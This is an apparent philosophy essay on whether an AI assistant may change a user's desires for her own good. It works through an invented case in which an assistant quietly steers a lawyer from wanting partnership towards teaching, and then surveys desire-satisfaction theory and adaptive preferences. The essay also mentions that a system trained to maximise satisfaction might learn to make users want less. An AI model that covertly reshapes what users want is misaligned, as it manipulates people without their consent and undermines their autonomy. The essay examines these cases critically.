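# When an AI May Change What a Person Wants for That Person's Own Good

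## What it means to change a desire rather than serve it

An AI assistant can serve the desires a person has, or it can reshape her, which means acting with the aim of changing what she desires or values. Whether anyone may reshape a person for her own good is an old question in ethics that comes up in debates about paternalism, psychiatry and religious conversion. The question arises again with AI assistants because many people now talk to one every day.

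In an invented example, the partnership case, Ana wants above all to become a partner at her law firm. She probably will not, and she is unhappy. She uses an AI assistant for her drafts and calendar, and often complains to it late in the evening. The assistant can help her try for partnership. Or it can, over some months, lead her to care less about partnership and more about teaching, by dwelling on the afternoons when she trains junior lawyers and not pursuing the subject when she mentions the promotion committee. Ana has not asked for this, but afterwards she would be content and would approve of what the assistant did.

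In real life nobody could be sure of that last part. Here it is assumed, so that any remaining disagreement is about ethics rather than forecasting.

### Desires, preferences and values

A desire is any state of wanting something, but philosophers disagree about what wanting is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival accounts tie desire to pleasure at the thought of having the thing, to its seeming good, or to the way one's attention keeps returning to reasons for having it. These usually occur together, but Ana could have some without the others. Suppose the assistant got her to stop volunteering for the cases that partners notice, but she still lay awake over the promotion list. Her conduct would have changed,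 but on most of these accounts her desire would not have. Even the action-based account allows for this, since she could still be disposed to volunteer while something else held her back.

Psychologists distinguish a desire, which has a single object, from a preference, which ranks one thing above another, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). The paper's own definition of preference is looser and includes any liking or disliking. Ana prefers partnership to teaching. An assistant could reverse that preference by weakening her desire for partnership or by strengthening her desire for teaching. The two are not equivalent, because weakening one desire without strengthening the other leaves her wanting less.

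Some desires are instrumental. Ana may want partnership for the money, or for her father's respect. Others are intrinsic, meaning she wants the thing at least partly for its own sake. Philosophers also describe an in-between kind, the realizer desire, where the thing wanted would count as an instance of something the person wants for itself. If Ana fundamentally wants to excel at something difficult, partnership is one way to do that and teaching law may be another. Leading her from one to the other would then leave her deepest desire unchanged. It is often hard to tell from the outside how deep a change goes.

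A value is a lasting commitment that a person uses to judge her own desires and choices. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, and they often treat this as matching a user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is unclear what matching preferences means once those preferences change. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead conform to the ideal of a good assistant, but this leaves open what a good assistant would do about Ana.

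A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that the power to form such desires is what makes us persons. An assistant could use them as a guide and change only the desires that a person wants to be rid of, but many second-order desires are instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants not to act on his urge to yell at a drunken reveller, because he does not want rocks thrown at his window. Ana might wish that she cared less about partnership only because caring hurts, and the wish would vanish once she was promoted. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak second-order desire should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also single out desires about how one's preferences are formed. Ana could be glad to care less about partnership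 and still not want software to cause the change.

### Four things an assistant might do

Suppose that after six months with the assistant Ana has stopped trying for partnership. Quite different things could explain it.

Ana's desire may change because she has learned something. Suppose she wanted partnership because she believed that partners control their own hours, and the assistant showed her that at her firm they do not. Her desire for partnership will weaken, but whatever she wanted the free hours for will matter to her as much as before. This is ordinary good advice. But information can also move a person without giving her a relevant reason. News of a colleague's heart attack might make Ana stop wanting promotion at all without telling her anything new about partnership. An assistant that chose such news for its effect on her would be reshaping her desires, even if everything it told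 her was true.

Alternatively, the assistant may have changed Ana's options or incentives, perhaps by finding her a part-time post at a law school. She then chooses differently because her options are different, and what she cares about need not have changed.

The assistant may instead have changed only Ana's behaviour. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges on this ground. They define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. The stock example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, nudging concerns means and not ends, because the nudger promotes the person's good as she sees it. An assistant that blocks out Ana's Friday afternoons for training juniors, and lets her cancel, is nudging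 her.

It is hard to change a person's behaviour without also changing their preferences. Franklin and colleagues note that preferences shape behaviour, but that behaviour often comes first and leads to new preferences. They call preference change an externality of behaviour change, meaning a by-product that the people changing the behaviour don't take into account. After twenty Fridays, Ana may simply like teaching. The boundary is also blurred in public health. In *Shaping people's preferences*, Kniess observes that anti-smoking policies often seek to cultivate a preference for healthy living. Liberal theorists defend these policies as serving preferences that people already have, but Kniess argues that shaping preferences can itself be permissible.

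The remaining possibility is that the assistant changed what Ana wants for its own sake. She has not given up a false belief, her options are the same, and she is not acting against her inclinations. This is the only hard case. Information, options and nudges leave her deeper desires unchanged, so we can ask whether the assistant served them. Once those desires change, it is no longer obvious whether to judge the assistant by the old ones or the new ones.

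### Influence that nobody aims at

Reshaping is deliberate, but much influence is not. Kniess (2021) notes in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* that the design of the social environment inevitably makes some choices easier than others. Even a cafeteria manager who sets out the food at random affects what people eat. An assistant that Ana uses daily is in the same position many times a day. When she asks what to do with a free evening, it has to put some suggestion first. When she complains about a senior colleague, it either dwells on the complaint or moves on to what she might do about it. Even a rule of never mentioning teaching unless Ana does would not be neutral, because it would tend to leave her ambition as it is. How much these small influences add up to is a matter for experiment, but the assistant cannot avoid having some overall effect on what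 she wants.

An assistant is not justified in deliberately influencing Ana for the better just because it will influence her anyway. Deliberate influence is harder to resist, whether or not it is also worse in itself. Accidental influence pushes a person in various directions, and she can drift back from it. A system that aims at a particular result can detect the drift and keep trying other approaches until she gets there.

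Not intending to change someone's desires is a weak defence when the change is foreseeable. Commercial recommender systems, which select what a user sees next, target behaviour such as clicks, purchases and time on the site. Franklin and colleagues describe how a feedback loop between behaviour and preference can escalate and change a user's tastes over time, although nobody chose the outcome. A developer who knows about such a loop and leaves it running has not reshaped anyone in the strict sense, but it would be odd to excuse the developer on that ground.

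### What is good for a person

Saying that a change is for Ana's own good requires a theory of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and by that measure the case for reshaping Ana looks simple, because she is unhappy now and would be content later. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as a device that would give you, for the rest of your life, whatever experiences you most value, with no sign that they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just experience doing them. The objection has less force against the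 assistant than it may seem to, because Ana's students and her teaching would be real.

According to desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are met. Economists adopted the theory because choices seem to reveal desires, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. Derek Parfit raised a problem for simply adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime. He imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. Taking it would add many satisfied desires, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start. One response is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. But an orphan raised for the monastery may prefer to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Counting only the desires a fully informed person would have resolves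 the monk's case, but not that of John Rawls's brilliant mathematician, who knows all about her options and wants above everything to count blades of grass. For Ana, much depends on whether creating a desire and then meeting it counts as a gain. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes views on which satisfying the preferences people already have is worth something, but creating new satisfied preferences is neutral.

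Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. On this view, Ana's contentment is only part of what determines whether partnership or teaching is better for her. Critics find this élitist, since it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some theorists reply with a hybrid view, on which the items on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. The hybrid view gives the assistant a possible reason to change Ana's desires. If teaching is the better life and Ana is indifferent to it, getting her to care about it would make it benefit her. But the list can also include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, and then changing her desires may be bad for her in that respect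 even if everything else improves.

No theory of well-being by itself determines what the assistant may do. A person can have definite opinions about which lives are good and still think nobody should interfere with anyone else's life.

### Overriding a choice and changing the chooser

Interfering with someone for her own good is paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin proposes three conditions for it: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will promote her welfare, interests or values. Weak paternalists would interfere only with the means people choose to achieve their ends. Strong paternalists would also stop people from pursuing ends that are mistaken or irrational. If a motorcyclist really prefers the wind in his hair to his safety, a weak paternalist has to let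 him ride without a helmet, but a strong paternalist may make him wear one.

Paternalism usually overrides a person's choice without changing what he wants. A motorcyclist made to wear a helmet by law may still want the wind in his hair, and he can resent the law, break it or campaign against it. If his desire were reshaped instead, he would put the helmet on willingly and have no complaint. Some people will find that gentler than a law because it leaves no desire frustrated. But it is also harder to check, because the first sign that an interference has gone wrong is normally a protest from the person affected, and successful reshaping removes the protest whether or not the change was good.

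*Internal and External Paternalism*, by the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, defines paternalism widely enough to cover both, since it counts manipulating a person as interfering with her decision-making. Ben-Moshe then asks by what standard the interferer judges her to be mistaken. In one of his cases, a man paralysed by a riding accident asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse can appeal to the man's own long-held values, whereas a physician who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks such beliefs mistaken is relying on society's values. Ben-Moshe thinks the intern's kind of interference is easier to justify. He also asks whether the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating, or only through some nonrational conversion.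 Both questions apply to Ana. An assistant that steered her towards teaching because of something she had valued for years would have a stronger justification than one that did so because its developers thought lawyers work too much.

People hold roughly five views on reshaping desires. Some think a person is better off with a desire that is easier to satisfy, so the assistant helps Ana by giving her one. A second group would permit the change only if her desire for partnership needs correcting, for instance because she formed it by adjusting to restricted options. A third cares mainly about the means, and would accept the change if Ana reached it by assessing the reasons herself. A fourth thinks only Ana may decide who to become, however well the assistant might choose for her. A fifth thinks her later approval can justify what the assistant did.

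## The view that a more easily satisfied desire makes a person better off

The case for giving Ana an easier desire starts from desire-satisfaction theory. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) adds that wanting something that never comes about makes a life go worse, and that the stronger the desire, the more its satisfaction helps and its frustration hurts. On the standard version, Ana's desire is satisfied when what she wants is the case, even if she feels nothing or never finds out. Satisfaction is therefore a match between what someone wants and how things are. The assistant can produce a match by getting Ana's firm to promote her or by getting her to want what the firm already gives her, and the theory doesn't favour the first over the second.

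Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that it is sometimes right to change what a person wants. In one example, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so parents who want her to have satisfied desires can only encourage other interests, such as painting or sport. Plenty of parents do this, and nobody finds it sinister. In another example, a couple can afford one honeymoon and want to spend it together, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. They can't both get what they want unless at least one of them comes to want something else. Zinke writes as a preference utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who gives priority to the desires people already have, because the basic idea that satisfied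 desires are good doesn't favor desires that came first.

It also seems wrong to judge every change by the desires a person had before it. Someone who stops wanting a thing usually stops working for it, so by the standard of her present desires, losing one of them will nearly always look like a mistake. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper on this problem, points out that children would then have been wrong to give up wanting to be astronauts. If we instead judge by the desires a person has afterwards, feasible desires look better. By that standard, someone who could acquire a desire either to go to Mars or to take up woodworking should choose the desire for woodworking, because she can satisfy it. The paper later rejects this reasoning, but it isn't obvious where the mistake is.

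### The partnership case in numbers

Suppose Ana's desire for partnership has a strength of 10. If the assistant leaves that desire alone, she will get 40% of what she wants, perhaps some of the cases and the standing but never the title. If the assistant changes what she wants, she will want to teach with a strength of 10 and get 90% of what she wants, but her old ambition will go unfulfilled. Satisfaction is a desire's strength multiplied by the share she gets, and frustration is the rest of that strength.

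| What counts | Leave the desire alone | Change it | Better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most satisfaction | 4 | 9 | Change |
| Least frustration, ignoring the abandoned desire | 6 | 1 | Change |
| Least frustration, counting the abandoned desire | 6 | 11 | Leave alone |
| Satisfaction of the original desire only | 4 | 0 | Leave alone |

Heathwood's version of the theory counts both satisfaction and frustration, so we can subtract frustration from satisfaction. Leaving Ana alone then scores −2. Changing her scores 8 if we ignore the abandoned desire, but if we count it in full, changing her also scores −2.

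The result depends a good deal on how much an abandoned desire counts. If it counts at half its strength, both options produce a frustration of 6. The result also depends on counting the new desire at all, and some philosophers object that a desire produced by a change cannot count in favour of that change. The comparison also assumes that a 10 measures the same thing before and after the change.

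### Arneson's pill

Ana would exchange one respectable ambition for another. The philosopher Richard Arneson described a much less appealing exchange in 2006. He imagines that he is married to Sam, attached to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will remove all these desires immediately and without hardship. Afterwards he will want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and his lifetime satisfaction will be higher.

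If more satisfaction is always better for him, he should take the pill. Most people would want him to refuse, even if Sam and the friends also had pills and would not miss him. John Rawls objected in 1982 that theories of this kind require people to be ready to give up any attachment or loyalty for a life with more overall satisfaction. It is hard to see how someone with that attitude could be attached to Sam at all.

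The same reasoning has stranger implications. Zinke imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied desires and then gives her the strongest possible desire for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. *The Desire Machine* describes a similar device and presents it as the desire theorist's counterpart to Nozick's experience machine. People who come out of it approve of everything that happens, including the injustices, and become lethargic because they have no reason to change anything. The lethargy may explain some of our dislike of the machine, but it can't explain all of it, because Arneson's pill leaves him busy and is still unattractive.

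A natural reply is that people also want to keep the desires they have. Arneson presumably wants to go on loving Sam, and the pill frustrates that second-order desire. Zinke answers that a careful manipulator would remove the second-order desire first. If Ana doesn't want software to meddle with her ambitions, the assistant would first get her not to mind. This answer works only if a desire stops counting once it is gone, the same assumption that puts Ana's frustration at 1 rather than 11. Someone who rejects that assumption will say that the assistant has overridden two of Ana's desires.

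Zinke does not think we should all enter her machine. She considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing desires first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. The rule allows the parents to steer the would-be pop star and keeps the rest of us out of the machine. It would probably protect Ana too, since she gets 40% of what she wants and satisfying her desires is therefore far from impossible. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule. The reasons for it seem to be about autonomy or being the author of one's own desires, and these don't fit naturally into a theory that values only satisfaction.

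### Three attempts to repair the theory

In Parfit's example, a drug produces a craving every morning. You would rather not be an addict and would always regret becoming one, but the regret is weaker than the cravings. Suppose each day's craving has a strength of 5 and each day's regret a strength of 2. A year of addiction then produces 1,825 units of satisfaction and 730 of frustration.

Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. An addict who compares a life with the drug to a life without it still prefers the life without it, so the daily cravings don't count. This works because the addiction leaves that overall judgement intact, but Arneson's pill would change it. After swallowing the pill, he would rank a whole life of sermons and television above a whole life with Sam. Ana would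 likewise rank the teaching life higher if she came to approve of what the assistant did. A theorist who counts global preferences still has to choose between the ranking from before the change and the ranking from after it. In practice, the remedy guards better against a clumsy manipulator, who leaves the person with regrets, than against a thorough one.

Christoph Fehige proposed a different solution in 1998, which he called antifrustrationism. He held that having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire at all, so only frustrated desires matter. On this view, the addict gains nothing from each dose and is worse off for the regret, and the pill's new pleasures give Arneson no reason to take it.

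Antifrustrationism is less help to Ana. It matches the second and third rows of the table, so it favours changing her unless her abandoned desire still counts. If that desire doesn't count, the assistant would do even better to remove Ana's ambition without replacing it, which would reduce her frustration to 0. The view supports the first half of Zinke's machine but makes the second half pointless. It also implies that a person who wants nothing is as well off as anyone can be, whereas *The Desire Machine* treats it as obvious that such a person would be better off with some desires. Fehige might accept this implication, since he invites comparison with the Buddha and the Stoics.

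A stricter rule counts only the desires that a person has regardless of what the assistant does. Ana wants partnership in either case, but she will come to want a teaching career only if the assistant makes her want it. So only her desire for partnership counts, and leaving her alone scores 4 while changing her desire scores 0. Under this rule, Arneson should also refuse the pill.

The rule seems to forbid too much. A child who would come to love the violin doesn't yet want to play it, so the later desire can't count in favour of lessons. Defenders can reply that the child is already disposed to enjoy music, or will want to be happy in any case, and that lessons serve those attitudes. I think most parents would accept that reply, but the assistant could use it too. Ana wants to be happy in any case and may already be disposed to enjoy teaching, so the score is no longer 4 to 0 once dispositions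 and general wishes count.

### When a desire counts

If Ana changes, her firm will pass her over at a time when she no longer wants promotion. Whether that is bad for her depends on how a desire theorist connects benefits and harms to times. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives the example of Gary, who longs to live in Japan at 21. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, and when he is 30 his employer posts him there for two years. Desire theorists disagree about whether the posting does him any good.

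Chris Heathwood thinks a person benefits only if the desire and its object exist at the same time, so Gary does not benefit. Dale Dorsey places the benefit at the time of the desire, so Gary's life at 21 went better because of something that happened nine years later. If we apply the same rules to frustration, Heathwood's rule implies that the failure of an ambition Ana no longer has cannot hurt her, and that changing what she wants produces the least frustration. Under Dorsey's rule, the failure makes the years in which she had the ambition go worse, so the abandoned desire counts. How much it counts may depend on how long she had it, and Heathwood notes that desire theorists agree less about duration than about strength.

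In Dorsey's version of the pill case, Faith, an Air Force pilot, has one more set of tests to pass before she becomes an astronaut, which she has long wanted. She could take a drug that would make her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking it would be imprudent, and he seems right. But he stipulates that Faith would pass the tests, so she would be giving up a desire she was about to satisfy completely. We can't infer much from her case about someone who can expect only 40% satisfaction.

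Krister Bykvist has proposed that one possible future life is better for a person than another if she would want the first, while leading it, more than she would want the second while leading that one. Ana would probably want her life as a teacher more than she would want her life as a disappointed associate, so this principle favours the change. *The Desire Machine* warns that such reasoning leads to the machine, since nobody wants her life more than a person who wants everything that happens in it.

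Choo defends a mixed view. A woman of fifty who wants to have sung well at karaoke as a student benefits now if she did, but Gary does not benefit from being in Japan. Choo appeals to intuitions about the two cases, which he admits not everyone shares, and to the principles that a person cannot benefit at a time when she lacks the relevant desire, or before everything the benefit depends on has happened. Gary is not yet in Japan at 21 and no longer wants to be there at 30, so on these principles he could not benefit at any time. But Choo's view has an awkward consequence for reshaping. If satisfied desires about the past are good for people, the assistant could apparently benefit Ana by getting her to want exactly the past she had.

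Many desires about the future are also conditional on lasting until then. At 21, Gary probably wanted to live in Japan later only if he still cared about it. If Ana's ambition is conditional in this way, losing it frustrates no desire. Other desires are unconditional. Choo wants to be taking care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he will want to then. Arneson's attachment to Sam is presumably unconditional too, which would explain why the pill seems so much worse than what the assistant does to Ana. But Choo thinks that satisfying even an unconditional desire doesn't benefit Gary once he has lost it, so a theorist who relies on this explanation has to accept that lost desires still count toward well-being, as Dorsey does.

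### Voorhoeve's argument against satisfaction as a standard

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve argues that the theory fails whichever date is chosen. He wants a public standard of welfare that a government could use to compare how well off people are. He criticizes an earlier proposal by Arneson, which defines a person's welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences she would have for herself after ideal deliberation with full information.

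Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's tastes and values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of values. Extended preferences therefore cover what sort of person to be. He illustrates the difference with Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker but would acquire a banker's values in the process.

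To measure Paul's extended preferences, Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the combination of life and values that Paul thinks best, being a successful artist with an artist's values. He assigns 0 to the worst, being a struggling artist with a banker's values. The value of any other combination is the chance of the best outcome at which Paul would be indifferent between having that combination for certain and gambling between the best and the worst. Paul's present life has a value of 0.8, because he would exchange it only for a gamble with more than an 80% chance of the best outcome. Paul puts life as a successful banker with a banker's values at 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would put the same life at 1.

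If we judge each life by the values Paul has while living it, going into banking raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Helping him become a banker then benefits him more than helping him remain an artist, although he wants to remain an artist. If we instead judge both lives by his present values, going into banking lowers his welfare to 0.3. But if he later became a contented banker, turning him back into an artist would still count as a benefit, even if he thought it would ruin his life. Averaging his values over time combines the two faults. If Paul had an artist's values for thirty years and has had a banker's for ten, evening classes in art appreciation would improve his welfare even though he sees no value in them.

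Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's values change without coercion or damage to his reasoning, perhaps through the company he keeps, so a desire theorist can't avoid the problem by discounting desires that arise from manipulation or similar causes.

The argument depends on people caring which values they have. Voorhoeve thinks this is part of being committed to anything. Someone devoted to ending world poverty wants to go on caring about it, and a loving partner takes steps to keep the love going. A person who ranked her possible values only by how easy they were to satisfy would have no real commitments. The problem does not arise for a hedonist. If she wants fish for her birthday and later comes to prefer steak, her extended preferences have not changed, so we can judge both dinners by the pleasure they give her.

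So it matters which kind of change Ana undergoes. If she ultimately wants to be happy, or to excel at something difficult, then moving from partnership to teaching is like moving from fish to steak. If being a partner is part of the person she wants to be, she is more like Paul, and the 9 in the table is only her later self's score for the teaching life, which her earlier self might have given a 3.

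Voorhoeve would replace satisfaction with a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important, such as health, job satisfaction and success in one's main endeavours. He also includes the conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want to have, which favours leaving Ana's ambition alone. But she would have more job satisfaction as a teacher, so the list doesn't settle her case either. His argument shows only that, once extended preferences can change, a satisfaction measure cannot fully match a person's own judgements of her welfare, because it must conflict with either her view of the change beforehand or her view of her life afterwards. A desire theorist might accept some conflict in order to have a measure.

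### What a desire theorist can still say against the pill

One option is to accept that some desires are worth more than others. *The Desire Machine* suggests that a satisfied desire benefits a person more if it is fitting, meaning that its object is worth wanting for someone in her position. Wanting every injustice that happens is not fitting, so the machine is bad for her. This may also explain what is wrong with Arneson's mindless work. But this option probably doesn't protect Ana, because with partnership at 4 and teaching at 9, partnership would have to be more than 2.25 times as fitting to change the result. Another drawback is that the theorist must accept a standard that does not come from what people actually want.

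The paper considers an alternative with fewer drawbacks, that a change is rational if it makes a person's desires more coherent with one another. This rules out suddenly replacing all her desires. But nobody's adult desires extend coherently from the ones she had at five, and we don't think growing up was irrational. Coherence also gives a person a reason to stay out of the machine without showing that her life inside it would be worse.

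Alternatively, the theorist can deny that the two lives are comparable. In discussing the pill, Arneson raises the thought that if a friend swallowed one by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. This removes the reason to give people the pill, but also any reason, for their own sake, to stop them from taking it.

Most desire theorists would probably rely on indirect reasons, and the most obvious is the risk of error. Suppose that if the reshaping fails, Ana stops trying for partnership but still wants it, and never comes to care about teaching. She then gets none of what she wants. If the abandoned desire doesn't count when the reshaping works, the assistant must succeed more than about 44% of the time for the attempt to be worth making. A system guessing from late-evening complaints won't succeed that often, but a better system could.

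The risk of abuse is harder to dismiss. A company with a poor product could raise its customers' satisfaction by getting them to want less, and an AI system trained to maximise measured satisfaction might learn to do the same. A law firm that promoted unfairly would be glad if its associates stopped minding. People already adjust their desires to restricted options, and an assistant that sped this up would remove much of the pressure to lift the restrictions. Users who knew that an assistant might do this would also stop confiding in it, which would make it worse at helping them get what they already want.

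These are good reasons for a general rule against such changes, and a desire theorist can hold firmly to it, but they don't show that the pill would be bad for the person who takes it. If the pill were reliable and nobody could misuse it, a theorist with only these objections would have to say that Arneson harms himself by turning it down.

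## The view that some desires deserve correction

Desire-satisfaction theory has trouble explaining what is wrong with Arneson's pill, because it weighs desires by their strength, whatever produced them. Other philosophers think some desires are faulty. Satisfying a faulty desire may do a person little good, and someone else may have reason to correct it. The example they discuss most is the adaptive preference, which a person forms by adjusting to restricted options, often under deprivation or oppression.

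### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in the early 1980s, using the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the fox's wants matter, he loses nothing when somebody keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he expected to go without them. Elster concluded that the fox's lack of interest in the grapes cannot justify an arrangement that caused it.

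Elster thinks the fault lies in how the fox's desire changes. The fox's mind relieves his frustration by downgrading the grapes he can't have, without his choosing or noticing it. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone deliberately shapes her own desires. A Stoic who practises wanting only what is within his control may end up as contented as the fox, but he knows what he is doing and wants to be a person with such desires.

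The fable of the fox and the grapes blurs the difference between a false belief and a change of taste. As people usually tell it, the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and tasting a ripe one would correct him. If he had instead lost his taste for grapes, he would not be mistaken about them. Elster's problem is more interesting in that version, because no fact about grapes would bring the desire back.

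But people acquire most of their tastes without noticing, so it isn't obvious why an unconscious process should discredit a preference. Ben Colburn answered in 2011 that adaptive preferences come from covert influence, meaning influence that can explain a preference only as long as the person is unaware of the explanation. To that extent she hasn't decided for herself what to prefer, and she is less autonomous. The Stoic can watch his exercises working and carry on. If the fox noticed that failing to reach the grapes had made him think they were sour, he would probably stop thinking so.

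### People who have learned to want little

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark from 1985 that someone hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness if he has "learned to have 'realistic' desires and to take pleasure in small mercies". Sen also thought that what is feasible affects what people dare to desire. A government that measured satisfied desires could therefore conclude that the people who have been poor longest need the least help. Sen's alternative, the capability approach, is based on what people are able to do and be.

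The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a version of this approach with a definite list of what is central to a person's quality of life. The list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Nussbaum keeps them because she thinks some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She also has men's preferences in mind. People have preferred not to grant women many of the items at all, or not on equal terms, and she doesn't think the age of such a preference counts in its favour.

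### What is wrong with not wanting to go to school

Suppose that Mina lives in a village where no school accepts girls or women, and that she says she doesn't want any schooling.

Elster would need to know how she came to think so. Perhaps she longed to go to school as a child, found the longing painful, and came to regard schoolwork as dull without noticing the change, which Elster calls sour grapes. If she instead decided at fifteen to stop dwelling on school and taught herself to enjoy other things, she has planned her character and Elster has no objection, although she still can't read. If she never thought about school because nobody she knew had been to one, it is unclear whether she has downgraded anything. That result is awkward, since a deprivation so complete that nobody thinks of the alternative seems worse than one that people notice and resent.

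Nussbaum's list of what governments should make possible includes education, so for her Mina's lack of interest, however it arose, is a poor reason to leave the village without a school. Mina would be free not to attend. The drawback is that someone must defend the list to people who don't want what is on it.

Serene Khader uses a standard of this kind but also considers the person's circumstances. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Ann Cudd reports that Khader calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions bad for basic flourishing, and if we believe that scrutiny of the preference and better conditions might persuade her to change it. The person need not have formed it unconsciously or irrationally. Khader also avoids claiming that the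 conditions caused the preference, because she does not want to portray women like Mina as mere victims. Her definition would therefore cover Mina if she had never thought about school.

Because of the condition about persuasion, calling a preference adaptive is partly a prediction that the person would change her mind. Suppose a school opened, and Mina was still not interested after a year of talking it over and watching her neighbours attend. That would be evidence that her preference was never adaptive in Khader's sense, even if it was bad for her.

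Khader thinks outsiders often misread people in Mina's position. Mina may say she doesn't want schooling when she means there is no point in wanting it. Her choices show only how she ranks the options she has. Harriet Baber, defending preference utilitarianism, similarly argues that the deprived women in these examples mostly don't prefer the lives they lead, and that this is why we think them badly off.

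Mina may also be refusing lessons to protect something else, like the woman in one of Khader's examples who risks HIV by not insisting on protection. That woman doesn't prefer unprotected sex, but she depends on her husband for income and physical safety and can't risk angering him. An outsider may also mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. If Mina spent six years learning from the village midwife, she has had an education that the outsider may not recognise.

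Khader's account seems to handle Mina's case best, because it neither depends on a hidden mental process nor condemns every woman who stays at home. But it makes "adaptive" a rather loose label. Khader allows that a person can act rationally on an adaptive preference, and says that outsiders should then change only the conditions. Cudd asks why we should call such a preference adaptive at all. If the only problem is the range of options, Mina has chosen sensibly and her preference needs no correction.

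### The defence of adaptive preferences

Everyone stops wanting some things because they can't have them. Hugh Breakey gives the example of telling ourselves to get over a pointless infatuation with a former lover, which hardly anybody would call irrational. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers dismiss are fully rational and worth pursuing. He assumes that an ordinary preference gives a person some reason to act on it, though other reasons may outweigh it. He adds that our preferences are generally sensitive to our past choices. If that sensitivity doesn't discredit our other preferences, we should presume that adaptive ones are rational too.

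Bruckner makes an exception for a preference that the person would not endorse if she reflected on it. She need not actually reflect. This lets him keep the Stoic's preference and reject the fox's, at least if the fox would be embarrassed by it.

The test is less reliable for Mina. She would reflect with the knowledge and values she acquired in a village without a school, and those may have adapted too. We could require her to reflect with full information about schooling, but Bruckner thinks that is too demanding. He admits he has not settled what kind of reflection counts. He also rejects the view that a person's talents determine which desires are worthy of her. In his opinion, someone who could have been a fine scientist but aims very low to avoid disappointment has not thereby wasted her life, though many people will disagree.

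*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues instead that some of these preferences involve an error in reasoning, because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. Mina might once have wanted schooling because it would make her independent. Now she says that she values independence as much as ever, and that staying away from school is independent because no teacher tells her what to do. She believes she has kept her old standard, but she has changed what she means by the word. This explains how an adaptive preference can survive reflection, since Mina would check it against a reason that had changed along with it. But the argument can't discredit all adaptive preferences, because people also revise what they mean by independence or success when they have learned something.

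Dale Dorsey argues that if these preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. A woman in a city might live next to a good school and never have cared to enter it. If illiteracy is bad for Mina, it is presumably bad for this woman too, although she has adapted to nothing. This is a strong objection to the view that adaptation makes a preference worse for the person who has it. It doesn't affect Elster's point about the fox, which concerns what other people can justify by citing the preference.

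Rosa Terlazzo argued in 2017 that adaptive preferences need not be bad for the people who have them. Her argument uses transformative experiences, which teach a person what she could not otherwise have known and change her core values. Suppose that Mina marries at seventeen and raises four children, and that her values form around that life. It may now be better for her than a schooled life would be. Terlazzo argues that this is possible on all the main theories of well-being. But she adds that the change may still have been a bad prospect for Mina as a girl, and that a different transformation, such as going away to school, might have been better for her. If Terlazzo is right, someone can want a school for Mina's daughters without telling Mina that her own life has gone badly.

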